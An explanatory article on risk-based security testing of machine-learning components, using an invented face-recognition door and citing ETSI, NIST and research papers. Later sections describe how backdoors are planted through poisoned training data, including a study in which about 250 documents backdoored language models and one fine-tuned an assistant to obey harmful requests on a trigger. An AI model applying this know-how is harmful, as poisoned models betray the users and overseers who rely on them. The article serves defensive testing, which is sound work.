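# Risk-based security testing of machine-learning components

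## How does testing a learned model differ from testing ordinary software?

Security testing is the search for ways an attacker could make a product leak information, give wrong results or stop working. Testers have done this to ordinary software for decades. A machine-learning (ML) component is a newer target, consisting of a trained model and the code that prepares its inputs and interprets its outputs. No team has time to try every attack on every part, so in risk-based testing, testers spend most of their effort where an attack is likely and would do a lot of harm.

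An ordinary program follows rules that a programmer wrote, whereas a learned model gets its behaviour from examples. Its developers choose a general formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are then set by training. Training computes the model's outputs for the examples, measures how far they are from the wanted outputs, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the gap, and repeats. The result is a file of numbers. Computer-vision models may have hundreds of millions of parameters, according to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), a manual for government test teams. A single parameter generally has no meaning that a person could identify by looking at it.

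Developers divide their examples before they start. The training data shape the parameters. The test data, typically 10 to 30 per cent of the whole, stay out of training altogether and show how the model does on inputs that played no part in making it. Without that separation, a model that had merely memorised its examples would look excellent. (Another portion, the validation data, guides the developers' choice of settings between training runs.)

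### A door that opens to faces

Take an invented case. A company protects its server room with a door that recognises staff by their faces. Four parts work in sequence:

- The camera takes a picture of whoever stands at the door.
- The liveness check, itself a trained model with some code around it, estimates whether the picture shows a living person or a photograph, a screen or a mask.
- The face matcher finds the face in the picture, cuts it out and scales it. A model then converts it into a list of numbers, which should come out similar for two pictures of the same person. Further code compares this list with the stored lists of enrolled staff and computes a similarity score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.80 or more (an illustrative figure) counts as a match.
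- The door control, which is ordinary software, releases the lock if the liveness check and the matcher have both given a positive result.

The matcher and the liveness check are both ML components. The four parts together form a subsystem because they perform one function. The whole system also includes the office where staff enrol, the guards, the alarm, and employees who prop the door open.

At unit level, testers examine one item alone, such as the collection of photographs, the cropping code or the model. At subsystem level they test the four parts together, and at system level they test the installed system in the building. Testing at one level does not replace testing at another, because a model may do very well on neat portraits and badly on the blurred frames that the building's camera produces on a winter evening.

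ETSI's *Security Testing of AI* (2024), a technical report from the European telecommunications standards body, describes a security weakness as something that lets an adversary violate confidentiality, integrity or availability. At the door, confidentiality means that outsiders cannot obtain the staff photographs or the model's parameters. Integrity means that nobody has altered the model or its data, and that the matcher's answers are right even when someone tries to make them wrong. Availability means that staff can get in when they need to. These properties can conflict, since a higher threshold keeps out more strangers but also more employees.

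### The badge reader it replaced

Suppose the door used to have a badge reader whose software had one rule: open if the card's number is on the staff list and the card has not expired. A tester can use that rule to write test cases (a valid card, an unlisted card, a card that expires today) and to work out the right answer for each.

No such sentence exists for the matcher, because nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels belong to the same person. That is why the company wanted a trained model. ETSI's *Test Methodology and Test Specification for ML-based Systems* (TR 103 910, 2025) treats such tasks as open-context problems. The surroundings are too varied to describe in full, so every specification rests on assumptions, and nobody can define when a set of test pictures is complete. The company can still require an answer within a second, or an error rate below a stated limit for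 certain kinds of lighting and camera angle, but these requirements apply to the results as a whole and do not specify the correct answer for any one picture.

Data need to be tested separately. When the staff list contained a wrong entry, the badge reader handled one card wrongly until someone corrected the list. Errors in training data are harder to fix. If one employee's folder contains pictures of her brother, training shifts the parameters towards treating the two as one person, and deleting the pictures afterwards does not reverse that shift. Testers therefore treat data as a test item, a term for anything under test, including documents. ETSI cites the term "dug", coined by Borg and colleagues, for the data counterpart of a bug. The Department of Defense wants test teams to look for corrupt and mislabelled records, groups with too few examples, and deliberate tampering.

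Learned models also differ from ordinary software in what counts as a failure. If a badge reader opens for one unlisted card, that single event proves it has a bug, whereas a single wrong acceptance by the matcher proves much less. Training extracts a statistical regularity from a limited sample, so ETSI expects some "natural" rate of error to remain. Testers have to judge whether that rate is tolerable against an acceptance criterion, a required result that the company sets before testing.

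Even the counting is less simple than it looks. Dividing failed test cases by all test cases gives a misleading figure if the cases do not occur in the proportions of real use. ETSI would have testers weight each case by its probability in operation:

error rate = Σ pᵢfᵢ / Σ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of case i in operation, and fᵢ is 1 if the case fails and 0 if it passes. Suppose testers present 10,000 strangers' faces, half in daylight and half at dusk, and the matcher accepts 5 in daylight and 50 at dusk (all figures illustrative). The raw error rate is 0.55 per cent. If 95 per cent of real attempts happen in daylight, the weighted rate is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1.0, or 0.145 per cent. This weighted rate estimates how often the matcher would accept a stranger by accident in daily use. It is the wrong figure to rely on for security, because an intruder would choose to try at dusk, when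 the rate is 1 per cent.

The Department of Defense likewise asks for separate measurements of average and worst-case performance, because many models are brittle, meaning that a very small change in input can sharply change the output. An aircraft's behavior changes fairly smoothly between two tested speeds, and engineers know from physics to expect an exception near the speed of sound. They have no comparable theory for predicting where a model's exceptions will occur, so a model can fail between two test points that it passed. Failures can also be hard to reproduce, since testers using a real camera may never get exactly the same picture again.

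Compiling the badge reader's source code twice produces programs that behave alike, but training the matcher twice on the same photographs often produces different results. ETSI attributes this to the random starting values of the parameters, the random selection of examples during training, and arithmetic on graphics processors that can vary from run to run. It gives no figures for how much the resulting models differ. A cautious interpretation is that a test result applies only to the parameter file that was tested, and that a second file from the same training process needs its own test.

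Repairing a learned model also differs from repairing ordinary software. A programmer can fix a badge reader that accepts cards on the day after they expire by finding the faulty comparison and changing one character. But if the matcher confuses two bearded colleagues, no line of code contains the mistake. ETSI considers it almost impossible to trace a specific failure to particular parameters, and warns that developers may have to rebuild the whole model. Improving the model in one respect can also make it worse in another, in ways developers don't control. Extra training pictures of bearded men might help it separate the two colleagues but worsen its results for women in headscarves.

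After a one-character repair, the badge reader's testers can reason about which cases the change could have affected. Retraining can change all the parameters at once, which produces a new model, so the earlier passes are evidence about a matcher that is no longer in use. Enrolling a new employee adds one stored list of numbers and leaves the parameters unchanged. The Department of Defense concludes that testing can no longer rely on fixed configurations and that an evaluation has to remain useful beyond the version tested. Models that keep adjusting themselves in service are even harder to evaluate, because their security can degrade, as ETSI warned in 2024, without a new release to prompt a retest.

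### The oracle problem and its substitutes

A tester needs a way to decide whether an output is correct, called a test oracle. For the badge reader, the oracle was the rule. For a trained model, testers do not know all the right answers in advance, which is called the oracle problem. They can use several substitutes for an oracle, but none should be trusted without checking.

The most familiar way to check a model's output is against labelled data, which are inputs to which people have attached the right answer. Labelling in bulk takes a great deal of work, even when the right answers are known, as they are for the company's door photographs. Labels also cover only the situations that somebody thought to photograph, and they can be wrong. If the brother's pictures are in the wrong folder of the test data, the test counts an error against a matcher that tells the siblings apart and passes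 one that confuses them.

A statistical oracle gives a probability instead of a pass or fail verdict. Suppose the limit is one wrong acceptance per 1,000 strangers, and testers see 6 wrong acceptances in 3,000 attempts. A matcher exactly at the limit would average 3. It would produce 6 or more by chance in about 8 of 100 such tests, so the result is suspicious but not conclusive. It would produce 10 or more in only about 1 of 1,000 tests. ETSI recommends statistical oracles where testers know the statistical properties of the data. This condition matters because the calculation above assumes independent attempts. If the 3,000 attempts come from 30 people who each stood before the camera 100 times, they are not independent and the probabilities are wrong.

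A tester can detect some errors without knowing the right answer. If a calculation inside the model returns the special value "not a number", the arithmetic has gone wrong, whatever the input was. This test oracle is easy to apply, but it detects only this kind of error.

In differential testing, testers run the same input through the component and a reference system that ought to agree with it, and treat any disagreement as a sign of a fault. For example, ETSI suggests running a model with identical parameters on two software libraries, PyTorch and TensorFlow. If the outputs differ, one library probably has a bug, even though nobody knows the right output. ETSI applies the same reasoning to models trained on the same data with separate implementations of a learning algorithm. The inference is weaker there because, as ETSI itself notes, training varies randomly, so two such models may disagree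 about a face with no bug in either. Agreement can also mislead, because the reference system has undiscovered errors of its own. Two face matchers trained on the same collection of photographs may well accept the same lookalike.

In metamorphic testing, testers change an input in a known way and compare the outputs before and after the change. They don't need to know the correct output for the original input, only a rule, called a metamorphic relation, for how the two outputs should relate. The rule may require the output to stay the same, rise or fall. For a face matcher, slightly brightening the picture should leave the decision unchanged, and a scarf over half the face should not raise the score.

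The rule can be false, as ETSI's own example shows. For a model that reads handwritten digits, ETSI suggests that flipping the image horizontally or vertically should not change the predicted digit. This is reasonable for a 0 or an 8. But if neither flip changes the digit, then doing both should not change it either, and a 6 flipped both ways is a 9. The test would therefore fail a model that correctly reads the result as a 9 and pass one that still outputs 6.

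Relations for faces have similar limits. If testers darken a picture enough, refusal becomes the right answer. Even a matcher that accepts everybody satisfies the brightness rule. ETSI acknowledges that a pass does not establish correctness and that the method does not yet scale to comprehensive testing. Metamorphic tests are probably best treated as a way to get more out of a modest set of labelled pictures, with a person checking every relation before anyone counts a violation as a fault.

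### What there is to test, and at which level

TR 103 910 names ten test items to which classical software testing pays little or no attention:

- data and labels;
- hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training;
- the loss function, which measures the gap between actual and wanted outputs;
- the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters;
- performance targets and acceptance criteria for training;
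- the network architecture and other basic design decisions;
- the model, with its software and all its parameter values;
- the framework, meaning the software libraries underneath;
- the pre-processing software from the development stage;
- additional components that fit the model into its surroundings, such as safety mechanisms and the code that prepares results.

ETSI also stretches the usual sequence of test levels to eight. The right-hand column applies them to the invented door.

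| Test level | What testers would examine |
|---|---|
| Data pipeline testing | The software that collects, stores and prepares photographs |
| Training pipeline testing | The software that turns photographs into a model |
| Data and data integration testing | The photographs and labels, including sets from several sources after merging |
| Component testing | The cropping code, the model and the threshold comparison |
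| Integration testing | The model with its cropping code, then with the threshold comparison, then with the liveness check as a safeguard |
| System testing | The complete entry system in a test environment |
| Acceptance testing | The same system at the real door |
| Runtime testing | The door in daily service |

In the simpler scheme of unit, subsystem and system testing, the levels from data pipeline testing through component testing are largely unit testing. Integration testing checks the parts as they are combined into the ML component and then into the subsystem. The remaining levels test the whole system.

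Many of the ten items on the list concern things that exist before the model is finished. A company that trains its own matcher can inspect them, but one that buys a matcher may receive a file of parameters and some documentation, without access to the photographs or the loss function. The buyer then cannot test at several of ETSI's levels unless the contract provides for it. The lists also include no criterion for when to stop testing. According to ETSI, it is still unclear how to show that the tests of a neural network are complete.

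### What practitioners find hardest

*Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues, 2026) lists qualities that a developer can test on an ML component before it goes into a larger system. The team, mostly from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, started with 163 quality attributes from three international standards and two earlier studies. After several rounds of card sorting and removing duplicates, they had 80 groups. They judged 44 of these testable at component level, then reduced them to 30 attributes in seven categories through further merging and debate.

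The security and privacy category has only two attributes. Privacy means that nobody can trace outputs back to personal information in the inputs. Resistance is the capability "to safeguard against malicious purposes".

In August and September 2025 the team surveyed practitioners by invitation at a government technology transition centre, a software research institute and a large industrial organisation, and received 22 complete responses. Participants rated the importance of each attribute and the difficulty of testing it on separate five-point scales. They rated resistance the hardest to test, followed by resilience (an acceptable level of service despite technical trouble), societal and ethical risk, interpretability and explainability. They rated resource use, retrainability, monitorability, reproducibility and response time the easiest.

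Reproducibility is a surprising inclusion in that group, given what ETSI says about random variation in training. The explanation may be that Lewis and colleagues count training as reproducible if it yields functionally equivalent models from similar data. That is fairly easy to check by training again and comparing the models, whether or not they turn out to be equivalent.

The survey also asked an open question about which properties people test or should test. Of the 128 answers, about 19 per cent concerned predictive quality, mainly accuracy. Privacy and availability came up once each.

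These rankings reflect the opinions of only 22 people, more than half of whom had at most a reading knowledge of quality attributes. Most difficulty ratings fell between moderately difficult and difficult, so the exact order could easily change with another 22 people, and Lewis and colleagues list the small sample as a threat to validity. Still, it is believable that resistance ranked first, because an attacker reacts to a test, unlike darkness or a network fault. The definition of resistance is also extremely broad. Its phrase "malicious purposes" covers a stranger with a printed photograph, a supplier who slips altered pictures into the training data, and a rival who copies the matcher by sending it thousands of queries. A tester cannot start on resistance until somebody has decided which of these people the door has to withstand.

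## How does a risk analysis decide which tests to run?

A risk analysis determines which attackers a component must withstand and how much testing each of them deserves. Security testers had a procedure for this before they had to deal with learned models. ETSI's *Risk-based Security Assessment and Testing Methodologies* (EG 203 251, 2015) describes it for large networked systems of any kind. ETSI defines risk as the combination of an event's consequences and its likelihood. Testers identify assets and the threats to them, estimate likelihoods and losses, and use those estimates to rank the tests. They then use the test results to correct the estimates and update the ranking.

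Reid (2024), in *Risk-Based Testing for AI*, argues that AI systems need the same procedure and differ only in their risks. (Stuart Reid convenes the working group for ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, a series of software-testing standards that requires all testing to be risk-based.)

### Assets and attackers

The analysts start by listing assets, meaning anything of value to the people concerned. For the server-room door, these include the equipment inside, the staff photographs, the matcher's parameter file, and a technician's ability to get in at three in the morning. ETSI advises drawing up this list for the whole system and reusing it for each component. The system-wide list matters for a face matcher because a wrong acceptance does harm only by giving someone access to what is behind the door. A matcher that sorts holiday pictures would need far less testing.

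Reid wants many kinds of people involved at this stage, since testers are unlikely to examine a part of the system in depth if nobody has identified its risks. A guard, for example, may know something the model's developers probably don't, such as that the night shift props the door open for the cleaners.

Next comes the threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows, can reach and can afford. For much of the vocabulary, testers can turn to Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as AI 100-2. It covers generative models, which produce text or images, separately from predictive ones such as the matcher. For predictive models, it classifies attacks by four things:

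- **Stage.** Poisoning happens during training. Evasion and attacks on privacy happen after deployment.
- **Goal.** The attacker wants to disrupt the service, make it give wrong answers, or extract information. NIST files the last of these under "privacy", which here includes stealing the model as well as learning about its training data.
- **Capabilities.** The attacker may control training data, the model's parameters, the inputs to the deployed model or the source code, or may be able to send queries and see the answers. A sixth entry, "label limit", is really a restriction: the attacker can add training examples but cannot choose their labels.
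- **Knowledge.** A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing, and gray-box attackers are in between.

A camera-operated lock can have three different threat models, and a test that represents one of them may be useless for the others. A stranger at the door can change what the camera sees but learns only whether the lock opens. An installer who can read the similarity scores in a log file learns much more from each attempt. Someone at the company that trained the matcher may know everything about it and also control the training data. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, but testers still use them to find out how a system performs against the worst possible adversary.

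The four headings don't cover the attacker's time, money and skill, so the company has to add these itself. NIST also leaves conventional attacks on the surrounding computers to other taxonomies. An analysis of the door has to include these attacks too, because a thief who can copy the parameter file from a badly protected server doesn't need clever queries.

### From attacks to test items

ETSI has the test manager assign each threat to a test item, choose a technique that can detect the weakness, and define when that test is complete. The NIST taxonomy helps with the assignment because it links each class of attack to the capabilities an attacker needs. An attack gets lower priority if no attacker can obtain those capabilities. The examples and test items below are for the invented door.

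| Attack and NIST number | Capability needed | Example at the door | Test item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion (NISTAML.022) | Control of inputs after deployment | A stranger wears patterned glasses to pass as an employee | Matcher, then matcher with liveness check |
| Backdoor poisoning (NISTAML.023) | Control of training data and later inputs | A supplier's employee makes the matcher accept anyone wearing a certain sticker | Training photographs and parameter file |
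| Membership inference (NISTAML.033) | Query access | An outsider works out whether a person's picture was in the training data | The matcher's similarity scores |
| Model extraction (NISTAML.031) | Query access | A rival copies the matcher through its software interface | That interface and its limits on queries |
| Energy-latency attack (NISTAML.014) | Query access | Someone presents pictures that take so long to process that staff cannot get in | The running matcher and its time limit |

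According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. A company that takes its own photographs and trains its own matcher might reasonably think an attacker is unlikely to have that control. It would have much less reason to think so if it had bought the matcher from a supplier it barely knows.

MITRE ATLAS, a knowledge base from an American non-profit, catalogues attackers' tactics and techniques along with mitigations. NIST also discusses mitigations, but ATLAS links them to techniques in a form that software can process. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) uses those links to identify which techniques a missing safeguard would have hindered. It also derives from ATLAS three attacker positions that testers can use as a checklist: someone in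 the supply chain, someone at the software interface, and an insider with access to data. ATLAS provides no method for a company to judge from its own records which techniques are feasible.

ISO/IEC's *Overview of testing AI systems* (2025), the technical specification TS 42119-2, applies the 29119 standards to AI. It identifies suitable test practices and techniques from the risks of an AI system and of its development and maintenance. *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026), by the certification company SGS, lists data quality testing, model testing and guidance on risks unique to AI among the specification's subjects.

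Reid's article gives an example of such a mapping. It lists incorrectly labelled data as a risk and label correctness testing as a treatment, and it matches adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) with adversarial testing. But Reid's lists omit membership inference, model extraction and backdoors, so a tester who relied on them alone could miss three of the five attacks in the table. Testers therefore need a security taxonomy as well as a general list of AI risks.

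### Estimating likelihood and loss

Reid explains that, ideally, a 50 per cent chance of losing $100,000 would be treated as a risk of $50,000. In practice, the business can rarely say what a failure would cost, and nobody can give a precise probability that a piece of software will fail. Reid therefore recommends rating likelihood and impact as high, medium or low and using the result only to compare risks. If one risk scores 9 and another 1, the first deserves more testing, but not nine times as much. Reid calls the ratings "informed guesses" and considers them good enough because the differences between risks are normally large.

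Reid also suggests raising the score of features that people use often. This makes sense for accidental failures, but a burglar may prefer to target the emergency mode that staff use once a year.

ETSI divides the likelihood of harm from an attack into three parts: whether somebody launches the attack, whether it succeeds, and whether success leads to the harm in question. Testing mostly helps estimate the second. For example, testers can measure how often patterned glasses fool the matcher, but not how likely a burglar is to try them.

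### Ranking the tests

ETSI tells test managers to weigh the effort of a test against its effect on the overall risk, but gives no formula for doing so. A simple one is:

score = likelihood × loss × chance of finding the flaw ÷ days of testing

Likelihood is the chance that someone exploits the weakness within a year, and loss is in thousands of euros. The score is the expected loss that one day of testing could reveal. The figures below are illustrative.

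| Test | Likelihood | Loss | Chance of finding the flaw | Days | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | 0.3 | 100 | 0.6 | 3 | 6 |
| Membership inference | 0.1 | 50 | 0.8 | 1 | 4 |
| Model extraction | 0.2 | 20 | 0.7 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Backdoor | 0.02 | 500 | 0.4 | 5 | 0.8 |

All four tests would take ten days. If the company has only five days, it runs the three highest-ranked tests and skips the backdoor test, even though a backdoor would cost more than the other three attacks together.

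The formula doesn't account for links between attacks. Somebody who has extracted a copy of the matcher can practise evasion on it in private. Schwerdtner, Greßner and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Models*, note that attacks often transfer between neural networks that do similar work, so even an imperfect copy may be enough for this. The extraction test therefore probably deserves more than 2.8. The formula also assumes that the company can fix the flaws it finds, which is far from certain with a learned model.

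### What if the likelihoods are guesses?

Suppose the analyst had put the likelihood of a backdoor at 0.2 instead of 0.02. The score becomes 0.2 × 500 × 0.4 ÷ 5 = 8, and the backdoor test moves from last place to first. That test takes all five days, so it displaces every test the company would otherwise have run. The company has no record of past backdoors from which to judge whether 2 or 20 per cent is closer to the truth. Reid's assurance about large differences between risks doesn't help here, because the uncertainty about this one likelihood is larger than the gap between the best and worst scores.

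An attacker who adapts makes the problem worse, because the likelihoods then depend partly on the test plan they are supposed to determine. A burglar who hears that the company tests thoroughly for evasion but never inspects purchased models has a reason to bribe someone at the supplier. Fog, by contrast, is equally common whatever the company tests.

One reply is to give each likelihood as a range, as ETSI recommends, and to make the range wide where the analyst knows little. A range of 0.02 to 0.2 gives the backdoor test a score anywhere from 0.8 to 8, so its place in the ranking is unknown. The company can then calculate the likelihood at which the decision changes. The other three tests together could reveal an expected loss of 18 + 4 + 2.8 = 24.8 thousand euros in five days. In the same time, the backdoor test could reveal 200 thousand euros times its likelihood, so it is the better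 use of the five days if the likelihood is above 0.124, or about one in eight. The analyst only needs to judge whether the likelihood is above or below that figure, and a morning spent with the supplier's records might be enough.

Another approach is to rank attacks by their severity and by what an attacker would need to carry them out, without guessing at anyone's intentions. Huang and colleagues do something similar. An assessor inspects configuration files, scan reports and similar records, and scores each safeguard from 0 to 3. Fixed rules then give each ATLAS technique a feasibility level from 0 to 3, alongside a separate impact level. Huang and colleagues stress that the feasibility level is not a probability.

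They tried the method on five open-source AI projects. When they set a selected group of safeguards to the top score, a summary index of feasibility and impact fell from 198 to 184 for one project and from 324 to 266 for another. They had already proved that stronger safeguards can never raise a technique's feasibility under their rules, so these falls show that the calculation works as designed, not that an attack became harder. The most dangerous remaining technique in each project stayed as feasible as before, because the safeguards against it were outside the selected group.

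Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, set out to measure damage and attacker effort for machine learning in autonomous vehicles. They concluded that no single value can represent the effort, and that assessors have to interpret four values individually. Ranking by attacker effort therefore requires a judgement about which kinds of effort would deter attackers. That is still better than guessing what attackers will do, since the company can at least examine what an attack takes.

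The company can also keep a minimum set of tests that it runs whatever the ranking. Reid says it is quite common to set a threshold and leave every risk below it untested, which is how the plan comes to omit a backdoor test with a score of 0.8. With a minimum set, the company might spend half a day each on membership inference, extraction and backdoors, give evasion its full three days, and keep half a day for retesting. The short tests would find less than the full ones, but the company would examine every class of attack, and attackers would gain less from learning the plan. ETSI recommends a related precaution for ordinary software, which is that security testers should add tests aimed at vulnerabilities nobody has yet identified. Of the three replies, the minimum set is probably the most useful against an adapting attacker, because it works even if every estimate is wrong.

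### Revising the ranking after results

When a test passes, the risk falls, but only as far as the test was capable of finding the flaw. Take the backdoor at 0.2, and assume that anyone who plants one will use it, so that 0.2 is simply the chance that the matcher contains one. The five-day test finds a backdoor with probability 0.4 and, let us assume, never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the remaining chance is:

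(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8) = 0.13

Five days of work have reduced the likelihood from 20 to 13 per cent. A different five-day search with the same chance of success would now score 5.2, below the 6 for evasion, so evasion comes next. ETSI likewise expects testers to consider the quality of a test before they use its result to lower a risk. A pass also covers only the attacks that the testers tried, and a real attacker may try others.

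When a test fails, Reid no longer calls the result a risk, because the problem is now known to exist. Since defects tend to cluster, Reid would also raise the estimated likelihood of failure for neighbouring parts and test them more. Neighbouring parts are usually easy to identify in ordinary software. For the matcher, similar conditions are a reasonable equivalent, so if strangers get in at dusk, testers should look at corridors with poor lighting and cameras with dirty lenses. Some failures will remain at release, and the acceptance criteria have to define which are tolerable.

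Testers also need to rank the tests again after retraining, because any tests that passed earlier were run on a model that is no longer in use. In such cases, ETSI advises testers to reorder existing tests by risk and run the most important ones first.

### Two methods made for machine learning

Few risk-based methods are designed specifically for machine learning, as ETSI TR 103 910 notes. It describes two, one that starts from the data and one that starts from the finished model.

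Felderer, in *Testing the Untestable*, presents a method developed with Foidl for deciding which data to check. The unit of risk is a feature, meaning one of the measured quantities a model takes as input, such as the temperature of a machine. Its risk combines two estimates:

- the probability that the feature's data are poor, judged from the quality of the source, the quality of the software that processes the data, and "data smells", which are suspicious signs in the values themselves;
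- the impact of poor data on the model's performance, judged from how important the feature is to the model.

The risk level determines which checks the team applies, how rigorous and automated they are, and in what order and how often they run. Felderer's example is a model that predicts when machines will need maintenance. One sensor is too sensitive, some timestamps are stored as text, and the code that rescales the voltage readings has no explicit rule for missing values. If the model relies heavily on voltage, the team should check that feature early and often.

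The method suits tables with named columns but fits the face matcher badly, because the importance of a single pixel means little. It also protects mainly against carelessness. Its criteria for data sources include access control and trustworthiness, but a competent poisoner would make the altered records look clean and, if possible, place them in a source the team trusts.

Schwerdtner and colleagues instead start from decision theory, where risk is the average loss over everything that might happen. They run the model on many inputs with many disturbances, such as fog, sensor noise or a deliberate attack, and record the loss each time. The average loss in one situation i is a key risk indicator, ρᵢ. The overall risk ρ is a weighted sum:

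ρ = Σ αᵢρᵢ, where the weights αᵢ add up to 1

A weight sets how much a situation counts, for instance based on how often it occurs where the model will operate. Because the individual results are stored, a team can change the weights for a new location without running the model again. The separate indicators also show where a model is weak and therefore where to test further.

The trial compared 20 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. The disturbances included changes in brightness, rotation, rain, fog, random noise and three kinds of attack. Training with a modified loss function made the classifiers considerably more robust to attacks but left their robustness to other disturbances about the same. A single score would have hidden this difference.

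But the trial did not measure risk, because its loss recorded only whether the predicted class changed and its final score averaged all the indicators without weighting them by likelihood. Schwerdtner and colleagues leave realistic losses and data distributions to later work. The trial showed that the bookkeeping is practical, but its indicators are closer to ordinary robustness scores.

Weighting by likelihood could also do harm in security testing, because an intruder chooses when to attack. Schwerdtner and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car in a city with regular fog and rain and a 0.1 per cent chance of an attack on a street sign. Suppose the attack always succeeds, while fog affects 10 per cent of pictures and causes an error in 5 per cent of those (the fog figures are illustrative). If all errors are equally serious, the attack adds 0.001 to the overall risk and fog adds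 0.005, so fog looks five times as important. For a door, the team should report the indicator for attacks separately and leave it out of the average.

(The term has since acquired another meaning. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), key risk indicators are measurements of an AI system's behaviour, such as benchmark scores, that serve as indirect evidence for the numbers in a risk model.)

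### Language-model features in regulated software

Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, adapts the procedure to large language models (LLMs) inside products such as clinical research software. Zhou groups the risks into six categories and attaches tests to each:

| Risk category | Main tests |
|---|---|
| Factual errors and omissions | Questions with reference answers from experts or official documents |
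| Harmful or out-of-scope advice | Requests that the assistant has to refuse or redirect |
| Privacy and security | Invented personal details planted in the data, and text containing hostile instructions |
| Bias and unfairness | Pairs of questions that differ only in a detail such as age or gender |
| Instability under change | A fixed set of tests, repeated after every update |
| Adversarial use and misuse | A search for prompts that defeat the safeguards |

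Each test also belongs to one of three layers of the product: the filters that enforce policy, the software that assembles prompts and retrieves documents, or the surrounding application with its screens and logs. When testers find hostile prompts that succeed, they turn some of them into permanent tests. Switching to a different model supplier might require running the full set, while a small change of wording might require only part of it.

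Zhou recommends the most testing for features with serious consequences, such as guidance that influences clinical work. Beyond that, the framework has no likelihoods or scores. A team can use it to identify what kinds of test to consider, but has to rank them itself.

The trial used an assistant that answers questions about a clinical research platform, and it shows little more than that the categories can be applied to a real product. Zhou lists examples of failures, such as mixing old and current procedures, repeating the planted personal details, and refusing less reliably after a change of model. The paper does not report how many tests the team ran, how many failed, or whether another way of choosing tests would have found the same problems. Zhou acknowledges that the framework still needs empirical evaluation across several organisations. The framework also sets no thresholds for passing.

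### Does risk-based selection find more serious flaws?

Reid writes that risk-based testing typically leaves fewer high-scoring risks to turn into problems after delivery. Felderer's slides list finding more defects, finding them earlier and finding the critical ones among its benefits. Neither gives any data. Schwerdtner and colleagues compared models, and Huang and colleagues compared projects before and after changes to their safeguards, but neither team compared ways of choosing tests. These works therefore offer very little evidence that risk-based selection finds more serious flaws than alternatives such as random selection or an experienced tester's intuition. The better argument for it is practical, because a company with five days to run ten days' worth of tests has to leave some out, and colleagues can challenge a written ranking more easily than a hunch.

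Researchers could properly compare testing with and without a risk analysis by planting flaws in several copies of a component, giving each team of testers the same number of days, and letting only some teams use the analysis. People outside the teams would have to judge how serious each flaw was. If those judgements came from the risk analysis, the teams that used it would appear more effective simply because they had looked for the flaws it rated as serious.

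## How are training data and acquired models checked for tampering?

In the illustrative test plan for the server-room door, a five-day backdoor test had only a 40 per cent chance of finding a backdoor that was there. The true figure is usually unknown, because it depends on an attacker who is trying to defeat such tests. Testers can search the training data, the finished model, or the records of where both came from, but a company that buys its matcher may have only the model.

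### How a backdoor gets into a model

Poisoning means changing training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. The crudest form makes the model worse at everything, which the company would soon notice. A backdoor makes the model misbehave only when an input contains a chosen trigger.

Suppose a supplier's employee puts pictures of fifty strangers wearing the same yellow sticker into one staff member's folder. Training adjusts the parameters until pictures from the same folder produce similar lists of numbers. The fifty faces have little in common, so the sticker is the easiest feature to use. The matcher is then likely to identify any stranger wearing that sticker as the staff member.

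An accuracy test would not reveal the backdoor. If the test photographs come from somewhere else, none of them shows the sticker, and the matcher scores as well as a clean one. If they come from the poisoned collection, a few may show the sticker, but those are also labelled with the wrong name, so the test counts the backdoor's answer as correct. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the general problem with a bank that orders a loan classifier from a dishonest supplier. The bank can confirm the classifier's accuracy on held-out data, but it cannot learn from random checks how the classifier treats inputs that almost never occur.

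The trigger can be a natural feature of a picture, such as a person wearing glasses, instead of an added sticker. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, describes attacks that only mislabel the pictures with such a feature and leave every picture unaltered. An attacker with access to the model can also edit its parameters or architecture directly without touching the training data, so even a perfect inspection of that data would find nothing.

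### How much poison is enough?

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested the assumption that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of a large language model's training text, such as 0.1 per cent. Earlier research had relied on this assumption, which made the attack seem harder as models grew, because even 0.1 per cent of a large model's training text is an enormous amount of writing.

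The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text per parameter, so the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained versions of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each training set and ran every configuration three times with different random seeds.

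Each poisoned document started as ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in gibberish. A model with a working backdoor would write gibberish after the phrase and normal text otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is high when words are hard to predict. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens.

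In smaller experiments, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the training data. In one, the team taught a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. In another, they fine-tuned a finished assistant (trained it a little further) to obey harmful requests after a trigger, and raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

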